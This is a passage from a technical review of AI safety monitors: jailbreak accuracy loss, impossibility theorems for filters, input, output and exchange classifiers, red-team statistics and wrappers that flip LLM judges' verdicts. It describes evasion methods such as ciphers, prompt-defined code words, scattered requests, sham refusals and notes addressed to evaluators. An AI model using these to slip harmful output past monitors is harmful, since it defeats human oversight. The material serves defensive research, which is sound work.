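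Across eight jailbreaks, the tax on accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to the jailbreak's success rate, the model's size or the difficulty of the mathematics. Simply reversing the refusal training restored almost all of the accuracy, so that training did not cause the loss. But only one of the eight methods, translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, resembles transformed text, and the highest taxes came from methods in which another language model rewrote the prompt. The study therefore shows that a jailbreak can get a reply without getting a correct one, but it can't show how much accuracy a model loses when it uses a cipher.

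### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on several Claude models with five sets of science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed as much thinking as possible. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% and Opus 4.6 from 92.4% to 87.3%. In the ten-step toy task, the Opus 4.6 scores correspond to a drop from 45% to 26%, far smaller than the drop for Opus 4.

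Stronger models decode transformed text better. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three models and found that success at decoding was closely related to accuracy. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from larger models because their jailbreaks included no ciphers. The two studies also scored models differently. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined user might.

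The tax persisted in some cases. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and 12.0% on the test that relies most on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differ in other ways. The tax also rose with the number of tokens that a jailbreak added to the prompt, but it did not clearly depend on how improbable the text was under a language model.

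For an output monitor, the accuracy losses on text that gets through matter most. Zhu and colleagues also ran the jailbreaks with 25 harmful prompts and checked the results with Anthropic's deployed classifier. It blocked most of the ciphers almost every time. A few complex ciphers got past it more than half the time, but the model lost roughly a third of its accuracy when using them. An automated attack that left the question itself unaltered reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, so accuracy loss offers little protection against attacks that don't need to transform the text.

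Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that the final answer is a single letter, so they hardly measure whether a model can write several pages in a cipher without mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models translated a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

Their own preliminary test of longer work suggests the same. They gave an AI agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without training to refuse, 30 open-ended biology tasks and measured its score under nine jailbreaks. Five of these were ciphers that the agent was supposed to use throughout. Its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions. The agent also kept slipping back into plain text. It stayed in cipher for 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and a monitor could have read the rest. A better-designed attack might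 keep the agent in cipher and lose less accuracy, so the 40% drop can't be assumed for long tasks in general.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The evidence supports this advice, because the loss varies too much between jailbreaks, models and tasks to serve as a safeguard, and it has shrunk on single questions as models have improved.

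### Censoring by meaning

If stronger models can write almost any transformation accurately, the monitor has to catch the transformed text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a monitor that judges replies by their meaning cannot succeed in general. They contrast this semantic censorship with syntactic censorship, which looks for fixed patterns such as the string "pineapple". A program can always check for a pattern, but a reply that passes the check may still be forbidden text in disguise.

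Glukhov and colleagues' first argument applies Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to replies that contain computer programs. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior, such as never printing the word "pineapple". The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They cite the difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

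The second argument covers replies of limited length, and transformed text is at its centre. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
2. If a text is forbidden, a transformed version is also forbidden for anyone who knows how to reverse it.
3. The monitor sees only the reply and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

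Under these assumptions, the monitor must permit either every possible reply or none. Suppose the rules permit "Top it with mushrooms" and forbid "Top it with pineapple". A reversible transformation can swap these two sentences and leave all others unchanged. A user who has agreed on that transformation with the model would read the mushroom sentence as the pineapple one. The monitor can't rule this out, so it must forbid the mushroom sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence.

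The proof is valid, but it treats every user who might have a secret code as if they did. A real monitor works with probabilities, and nearly everyone who receives a recipe for mushroom pizza wants it for cooking. The swap is also useful only when the user can anticipate the message. Someone who doesn't know the forbidden answer needs a rule that works on any text, such as moving each letter three places along the alphabet, and such rules usually produce odd-looking text. The model must also follow the rule without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models may fail at this, but that a model with a code interpreter could do it reliably.

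The third assumption is the easiest for an operator to change. The user has to describe the rule to the model somewhere, normally in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't apply to a monitor that sees both sides of the conversation, but they still expect such a monitor to face the difficulty of judging programs.

### Theorems on prompt and output filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on output filters that holds even when they also read the prompt. Its main theorem is about filters that read only the prompt. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones.

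The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Ball and colleagues' version starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q. The creator publishes their product n and a number r, and the solution is the remainder when r, raised to the power 2ᵗ, is divided by n. The only known method for solving it without the primes is to start with r and square t times in a row. The creator, who knows the primes, can replace the huge exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

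As a small example of the shortcut, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. A solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, is left with 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 at once. With large primes and a large t, the creator can take a fraction of a second and the solver years. The theorem depends on the widely held but unproven belief that the solver has no shortcut.

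In the proof, a malicious user locks a harmful request with such a puzzle and hides it in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially built model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and follows the request, but a filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model and the user share a secret key, or the model has a public key. These versions hold even against filters with more computing power than the model.

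The output theorem uses the same machinery differently. It states that for every language model whose replies vary enough, there exist a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies. Ball and colleagues represent the definition of harm by an oracle, an imaginary judge that scores each reply for harm and that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

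| | Prompt theorem | Output theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the reply |
| The filter's computing power | Much less than the model's | Can exceed the model's, but not enough to solve the puzzle |
| What the proof constructs | A model and a source of harmful prompts | A model and a definition of harm |
| What solves the puzzle | The model | The oracle that defines harm |

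Both theorems are about what can exist, and they don't show that any model in use today hides puzzles in its text or that anyone's actual rules resemble the oracle. Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before. They cite a flaw in smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Many people had seen the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to assume that prompt filters will work on an untrusted model, but it is weaker evidence about an ordinary model whose developer also runs the monitor.

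### Does readable text escape the output theorem?

Ball and colleagues limit the output theorem to cases where harm is difficult to judge. They write that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to judge. One could therefore argue that the theorem does not cover transformed text, since by definition a person can recover its content.

Let D be whatever the reader does to turn a reply x into plain text, and let J be a check of whether plain text breaks the rules. If both take a reasonable amount of time, then

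F(x) = J(D(x))

is a working output filter, and it takes only as long as the two steps together. For the pineapple rule, D might decode base64 and J might search for the name of the fruit. The output theorem describes replies for which no such F exists, so a reply that a person can both decode and recognize as forbidden isn't among them. In the proof, the harmful content sits behind a puzzle that no reader could solve either. In Shannon's terms that is concealment combined with encryption, and transformed text is neither.

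The argument is sound, but it needs both D and J. Without J, even perfect decoding achieves nothing. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. A reader can understand every sentence and still not see what the plan would do. The same is true of a long computer program. Normalizing the text would not help a monitor in these cases, because spelling is not what makes the plan or program hard to judge.

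The argument also shows only that a filter exists, and running that filter may take a lot of compute. If the reader is a person solving a riddle, an equally capable program might need to be as large as the guarded model. Operators want monitors that use much less compute than that. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, guarded Claude Opus 4 with a system whose larger classifier was a fine-tuned version of Haiku 4.5, which failed to read some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. This resembles the imbalance in the prompt theorem, though without cryptography. A monitor with less compute can partly make up for it by flagging ciphers outright, as Anthropic's 2025 input classifier did. Probes avoid some of the imbalance by reusing the guarded model's computation, and the theorems don't cover monitors with access to a model's internals.

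Finally, D may depend on information that an output-only classifier of any size never receives, such as the prompt that defined a code word.

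## Input filters, output filters and classifiers that read both

A monitor that reads only replies may lack the information to decode a code word, and one that reads only prompts has to predict what the model will write. Operators can run one of each, or they can give both texts to a single classifier, which takes more compute but can use the prompt to interpret the reply.

### What the prompt and the reply each reveal

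A forbidden request can take any form that the guarded model understands. To get the word "pineapple" from a chatbot that isn't allowed to say it, someone can ask about Hawaiian pizza, give it a crossword clue or ask which bromeliads people eat. None of these prompts contains the word, and any of them could come from an ordinary user.

The reply can vary less than the request. However the user asks, the reply is useful only if a person can recover "pineapple" from it by sight, with a decoder or with a key. An output monitor therefore reads the forbidden content in some form, while an input monitor reads only a clue to what that content might be.

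*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) based an early case for output filtering on this difference. Its rule, as simple as the pineapple rule, was that the model must never write "purple" or "Purple". A defense can fail because it defines forbidden text badly or because it enforces a good definition badly. With a rule this simple, it can fail only in enforcement.

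Kim and colleagues collected 3,552 questions likely to prompt the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make, and fine-tuned three small open models to avoid it. The best versions avoided it on every ordinary test question. The researchers then used an automated search to find strings of characters that, when added to a prompt, made the models use the word again. With these strings, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Retraining on such strings gave complete protection against others from the same search, but after a new search against the retrained models, they avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time.

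Defenses that acted on the prompt did little better. One paraphrased the prompt, another put examples of refusals before it, and a third rejected prompts that looked statistically unnatural. After Kim and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the systems kept the word out of their output between 0% and 37.5% of the time.

An output filter for this rule only has to search the reply for two strings. The filter doesn't read the prompt, so no prompt can stop the search. The first version of the paper, *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, calls this approach "perfectly robust" for such a definition.

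Kim and colleagues also tried output filtering on a published toxicity test that scores replies with a program called Perspective API. When they used the same program as the filter, the measured toxicity of five models fell from between 32% and 92% to zero. This result was guaranteed because the same program filtered and scored the replies, and they present it as a criticism of the test. A filter based on a poor definition of unsafe output can also block harmless answers. When they used a classifier from another safety test as the filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

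Transformed text can convey a forbidden idea without meeting the written definition of an unsafe reply. Under the purple rule, "p u r p l e" and "the color of a ripe aubergine" are both safe, so a filter can enforce the rule perfectly while every reader still gets the idea. Kim and colleagues list the gap between the written definition and the truly unsafe replies as a separate weakness. They also assume, for simplicity, that whether a reply is safe doesn't depend on the prompt. Code words break that assumption because the prompt can set their meaning.

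*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about a fixed set of secrets. A filter that searched replies for those secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The paper explains that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the filter only has to check for a short, known list. This is a strong argument for secrets in their original form, but a filter for transformed text has to cover the far longer list of texts from which a person could work out a secret.

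### Evidence from untransformed replies

Recent measurements support the idea that replies contain information that prompts lack. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had an LLM judge label the 41,944 usable replies. The source datasets marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but the judge labeled only 3.7% of the replies harmful. 509 prompts got a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 got one from all seven. Part of the gap comes from the datasets' labels, because "malicious" often meant an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for something harmful. Even so, whether a reply was harmful depended heavily on which model answered, and a prompt doesn't contain that information.

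Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts with replies, and tested them with and without the reply. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful cases caught across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04 on this data. The best classifier scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it. The other four scored 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply and 0.38 to 0.51 without it.

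The comparison is somewhat unfair to input classifiers. All five classifiers had learned from prompts and replies together, so removing the reply gave them an unfamiliar task. Mishra and colleagues note that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. They also found that the first 30% of a reply was enough to reach roughly 85–95% of the full score, which is encouraging for streaming monitors. But their study did not cover transformed replies, and a transformation might delay or hide the revealing words.

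In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) looked for cases where the reply was more harmful than the prompt. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts, collected replies from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and rated the severity of both. The reply was more severe in 40 cases, and 32 of those began with a prompt rated safe. A pipeline that checks replies only when the prompt looks risky, like the one in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, would miss all 32. But annotators rated 29 of the 32 replies at the lowest harmful level and none at the highest. All seven of the most severe replies followed prompts that were already harmful.

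A model that can read the harmful content may still misjudge it. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade the same texts, and it found 92% of the harm that annotators had marked in prompts but only 48% of the harm they had marked in replies. About three quarters of its flags on replies were wrong. Harmful replies were rare in this collection, which raises the share of flags that are wrong but doesn't explain why the model missed about half of the harm. Many of its errors involved educational explanations or harmless replies that contained alarming words.

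Tests of commercial and open filters also gave mixed results. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten kinds of jailbreak. When a jailbreak wrapped the request in code, OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 1–10% of prompts, depending on the guarded model, but 19–59% of replies. When a jailbreak built up to the request over several turns, the service flagged 76% of prompts but only 10–17% of replies.

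The reply figures understate how well the output filters worked, because they include attempts that the model refused or answered harmlessly, and a good output monitor should let those replies through. High detection rates on prompts can also be misleading. Prompt-Guard, one of the six filters, flagged almost every jailbreak prompt in most of the tests, but it also flagged every harmless prompt on related topics that Xin and colleagues gave it.

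### What the 2025 ablation measured

Sharma and colleagues ran an ablation on a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, comparing versions with different parts missing to estimate how much each part contributes. The attacks came from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had offered outside participants up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the participants' prompts against four set-ups. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from an unrestricted model.

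| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, never trained to refuse | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The figure in the first row is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think that participants trying to get past the classifiers had changed the meaning of the questions so much that the answers no longer met the standard.

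The comparison has no row for a model with only an output classifier, so it doesn't show how well the output classifier works alone. If adding a classifier never helps an attacker, the attack success rate for that model must lie between 0.5% and 14%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded against the input classifier alone, reducing the success rate from 2% to 0.5%. As a rough guess, it would stop the same share without the input classifier, which would reduce the 14% to 3.5%.

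If that guess is right, the two classifiers would be much closer in strength than they look in the table. The input classifier appears to remove 12 percentage points and the output classifier only 1.5, but the input classifier ran first, so its 12 points include every attack that both could stop. The guess could be wrong in either direction. Attacks that get past an input classifier may come from the most skilled participants, who also disguise the reply well. Or they may come from participants who put all their effort into disguising the request and get a reply in plain English that any output classifier would catch.

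The results also call for caution because participants knew how the system worked, as Anthropic had told them, and wrote their prompts to get past both classifiers together. People facing only an output classifier would have written different prompts. Attacks had low success rates, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which few operators could accept. An improved version did better on the same prompts and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, but no participant had designed attacks against it.

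Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons why Anthropic's output classifiers did well on unfamiliar attacks. The first is that only the prompts were unfamiliar. If so, the advantage should last as long as many new ways of asking lead to the same few kinds of answer. It will end when users disguise the reply as well as the request. The second reason is that the attacks muddled the guarded model's answers, which will probably matter less as models improve.

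### Blocking a code before the model uses it

Sharma and colleagues knew that an output-only classifier could not interpret every disguised reply, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or otherwise make the reply impossible to understand without the prompt. If a user writes "from now on, call pineapple 'the guest'", the input classifier can flag the definition, so the output-only classifier doesn't need to interpret "the guest". This reliance on the input classifier is the reason for the broad ban on ciphers and private languages.

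Under its written instructions, the input classifier should also flag code words that are "obvious substitutions", but leave an innocent cake recipe alone if nothing about it seems strange. Sharma and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to an LLM judge that read only replies. Such a judge can catch a clumsy substitution like "Cut off the guest's leafy crown and remove the spiky skin", because the description reveals the fruit, but "add the guest" contains no such clue.

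Blocking codes at the prompt is difficult because people often define terms for ordinary reasons, such as calling a company "the Supplier" in a contract, naming a variable in a program or giving a character a nickname in a novel. A classifier that blocks every definition will block these too, but allowing everyday definitions will let some codes through.

The other weakness is that a prompt can set up a code without announcing it. Cunningham and colleagues report that some red-teamers used riddles and metaphors in ordinary language, which don't look like ciphers. Others broke a request into pieces and scattered them through a long, harmless-looking text, leaving the model to put them together. Both approaches got past an input classifier combined with an output-only classifier. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the system judging prompts and replies separately, while the jailbreaks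 worked by linking the two.

### Reading the reply beside the prompt

Two classifiers that work separately can't avoid some mistakes, however well their developers train them. For example, a rule might forbid pineapple and permit mushrooms. A user defines "the guest" as either pineapple or mushrooms, and the model's reply either uses the term or doesn't.

| | Reply: "Add the guest" | Reply: "Add the cheese" |
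|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "the guest" means pineapple | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Prompt: "the guest" means mushrooms | Permitted | Permitted |

A system with two separate classifiers blocks an exchange if either one flags the text it reads. To stop the forbidden exchange, the input classifier has to block everything in the first row, or the output-only classifier has to block everything in the first column. Either choice also blocks a permitted exchange. More training can't fix this, because the input classifier receives the same prompt across the row and the output-only classifier receives the same reply down the column.

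The same point can be written in symbols. Let x be the prompt, y the reply, and f, g and h the scores from an input, output-only and exchange classifier. The two designs block when

- separate classifiers: f(x) > τ₁ or g(y) > τ₂
- exchange classifier: h(x, y) > τ

The function h can depend on the combination of x and y, so it can single out one cell of the table. It can also copy any decision the separate classifiers would make. The best possible exchange classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible pair. But training doesn't always find the best classifier, so the advantage still has to be tested.

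Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier works in the following steps, shown here with invented scores and a threshold of 0.80:

1. The classifier reads the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. "Let's call pineapple 'the guest'. How do I make a Hawaiian pizza?" scores 0.40. Nicknames are common, so the system lets the prompt through.
2. The guarded model starts its reply, and the system sends the new tokens to the classifier in batches. After "Spread the sauce and cheese", the score is 0.35.
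3. The classifier judges each new batch together with the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. After "then add ham and the guest", the score rises to 0.95.
4. The score is above the threshold, so the system stops the reply.

An output-only classifier might give the same reply 0.05 from beginning to end, since nothing in the reply says what the guest is.

The software stores the intermediate results the first time it processes the prompt and reuses them, because processing the whole prompt again for each batch would take a lot of computation. This technique is called prompt caching.

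An exchange classifier can also take the model's response into account before blocking a slightly odd prompt, whereas an input classifier must either block the prompt at the start or let it through with no later chance to intervene. If the model answers "I'd use mushrooms instead", the exchange classifier's score stays low and the user gets a harmless reply.

Cunningham and colleagues expected exchange classifiers to help with scattered requests as well. The pieces may look harmless in the prompt, but when the model reassembles them in its reply, the result often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. The team found that their ordinary input classifier could serve as an exchange classifier without special training. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) had already proposed a "transcript classifier" that judges the whole conversation.

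Reading the prompt helps a classifier decode the output only if the prompt contains the key to the code. A customer who is allowed to fine-tune a model might teach it a code during training, and the later conversation would not contain the key. The key might also appear in an earlier conversation that the guarded model has access to but the classifier doesn't receive. Operators can fix the second problem by giving the classifier everything that the guarded model reads.

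An exchange classifier can also be misled by material the user writes for that purpose. An output-only classifier partly avoids this weakness because it reads only what the guarded model writes, so the user has to go through the model to reach it. This is a good reason to run both. Cunningham and colleagues mention the combination as a possible extra layer of defense, but for simplicity they tested the exchange classifier without a separate output classifier.

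### The red-team comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by inviting people to attack them. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Each system had eight target questions. An answer counted if a language model, using a list of expected details, judged it at least half as good as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

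| | Input and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Model that reads the replies | A smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
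| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

Anthropic says this cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The rate did fall by that much, but the comparison is based on very few events. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, where the older system's rate would have produced about four.

A simple test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Participants found 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and 24.5% of those queries went to the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would do so is

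P = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

If the two designs were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor would still appear about one time in four. A 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older system's rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test treats the vulnerabilities as independent but a skilled participant may find several related ones.

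The attacks that answered all eight questions give even weaker evidence. If the systems were equally robust, there would be about a 64% chance that at most one of the five attacks was against the exchange classifier. The 100-hour figure comes from a single case, and participants reported their own times. Participants needed 33 hours on average to find a high-risk vulnerability in a later system that also read both sides of the conversation, so 100 hours may not be typical of the design.

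Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to reading the prompt. The exchange system used a larger model to read replies, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more jailbreaks, so an output-only classifier of the same size might have achieved some of the improvement. The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work suggests that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Any effect could have helped or hurt the system's robustness, since Opus 4 might have been better at refusing harmful requests or better at answering them in disguised text.

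The exchange classifier achieved its lower vulnerability rate without refusing more people. Both systems had thresholds set for the same refusal rate on WildChat. In their first week of use, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic and the older pair refused 0.073%. The two-by-two table would predict fewer unnecessary refusals, but the exchange classifier's larger size could also explain them.

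Two later Anthropic systems, a cascade and the production version, also judged replies in context. Adding their results gives a total of 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test against the older pair gives a probability just under 0.05. But those systems also had newer classifiers, and one used probes, so the combined result is stronger evidence that Anthropic's defenses improved than that reading the prompt caused the improvement.

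For code words, the logical argument is much stronger than the red-team results, because no output-only classifier of any size can tell two identical replies apart. How much this matters in practice depends on how many successful attacks produce replies that can't be understood without the prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 15 vulnerabilities that way. A cleaner experiment would use one guarded model and two classifiers of the same size, only one of which receives the prompt, and would report code words separately from disguises that anyone can decode.

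## How wording and framing change an LLM judge's verdict

An exchange classifier has the information it needs to interpret a code word, but a monitor with all the information can still reach the wrong verdict. LLM judges sometimes do so even when every forbidden word is undisguised. For example, some judges classify a whole reply as a refusal when the chatbot politely declines to discuss pineapple and then recommends it in the next sentence.

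### How a judge reaches a verdict

LLM judges differ in the instructions they receive and in how they answer. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds in *Style Over Substance*. They gave general chat models grading instructions and asked two yes-or-no questions, whether the reply refused and whether it gave practical help with the harmful request. Llama Guard 4, a model trained for moderation, received the request and reply as a conversation, without instructions, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b received a policy and reasoned in writing before it answered. *CourtGuard* (2026), which uses the same model, puts the policy in one block and the request and reply in another, and gets the reasoning separately from the verdict.

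The last step is the same for all of them. The judge computes a probability for each possible next token. At temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the software picks the most probable one. The verdict is "unsafe" if that word is more probable than "safe".

Every token in the input can affect the probabilities behind a judge's verdict, including those in a polite opening sentence. Even the model's separation of instructions from the text under review is only a learned behavior. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then added a note to the evaluator at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 77.3% of a small Qwen model's.

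Tone can change a judge's verdict because it is usually informative. Models tend to apologize when they refuse, so an apology is good evidence that a reply is safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) imagine a dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. If only 2% of the unsafe replies do, an apology multiplies the odds that a reply is safe by 40. When the content of an apologetic reply, taken alone, makes it 20 times as likely to be unsafe as safe, a judge that simply combines the two clues will consider the reply twice as likely to be safe as unsafe.

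The judge mistakenly treats the apology and the content as separate clues. The apology is irrelevant once the reply has named the pineapple, but a judge that has rarely seen both together has had little chance to learn this.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges by pairing each reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy as safer by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R Plus showed almost no preference and Command R preferred the copy without the apology. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models, with an apology shifting the win rate by at most 15 points. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models, which are judges trained specifically for safety, also treat this kind of wording as a sign of safety. The study kept the prompt and the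 harmful content fixed and varied only a short refusal.

### Nine wrappers and eight judges

Zhou and colleagues measured how often framing changes a safety verdict. They took 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts. They added fixed text, which they call a wrapper, before or after each reply. A byte-by-byte check confirmed that the original reply was intact in all 2,700 wrapped versions.

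Six wrappers were meant to make harmful replies sound safe. Four only add commentary: a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, a fake block of safety reasoning, and a moralizing ending. The fifth claims the material is for a university course. The sixth pretends to refuse, then presents the answer as hypothetical. Three more were meant to make refusals sound dangerous by adding a closing lecture, an opening that mentions harmful topics, or a false promise of the requested information.

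The protocol has four steps:

1. The judge scores each original reply, and the researchers keep those it got right.
2. The judge scores the same replies with a wrapper. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change.
3. The judge scores the original replies three times. The noise floor is the share that do not get the same verdict each time.
4. The researchers count changes in both directions across all the replies, including those the judge first got wrong, and test whether one direction dominates.

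The fourth step uses McNemar's test. If a wrapper had no systematic effect, changes toward "safe" and toward "unsafe" would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the sham refusal moved 58 verdicts toward "safe" and 2 toward "unsafe". The probability of a split at least that uneven is

p = 2 × (1 + 60 + 1,770) / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵

The table gives the flip rates on harmful replies for the three most effective wrappers. GPT-4o-mini appears twice because Zhou and colleagues ran it with two sets of grading instructions.

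| Judge | Noise floor | Sham refusal | University course | Ethical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
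| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The eighth judge was a simple keyword matcher, included for comparison. When the false promise of information came first, it marked as unsafe every refusal it had previously scored correctly.

The judges had different weaknesses. The sham refusal worked best on GPT-4o-mini, and the university course worked best on Llama Guard 4 but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. No wrapper flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is below its noise floor. It was the only judge that reasoned at length before answering, which may explain its stability, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as stable on harmful replies without doing so. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts on the same text varied more often than any wrapper changed them, so its flip rates are weak evidence of the wrappers' effects.

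Some wrappers made judges stricter. For example, the moralizing ending led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful replies it had missed, and caused no new misses. A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it would also score the harmful part before reaching the ending, so framing at the beginning is the greater concern.

A sham refusal arguably adds a claim to the message as well as changing its tone, so Zhou and colleagues report the commentary-only wrappers separately. These wrappers flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, several times each model's noise floor. The evidence for individual wrappers in this group is weaker. For example, the ethical reflection moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts toward "safe" and 5 the other way. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time, even before correcting for the nine wrappers tested.

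Two people checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten were all replies wrongly labeled in the dataset as refusals when they contained harmful help. All 44 flips on harmful replies were errors by the judge. But one of the annotators was an author, and the independent one labeled only 40 items.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that both vulnerable judges are most reliable when the harmful content looks like code, since neither flipped on any reply about malware. But there were only 17 such replies for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for Llama Guard 4. If each judge had flipped on these replies at its average rate, the chance of seeing no flips would be about 2% for GPT-4o-mini and 14% for Llama Guard 4. Malware was also one of ten categories, any of which could have shown such a gap by chance.

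### Restyling the whole reply

A user can also ask for the whole answer in a different style, such as a bedtime story about a pizza and its favorite fruit. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested this with 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. Another language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and keywords. Four open safety judges then assessed every version. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

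| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
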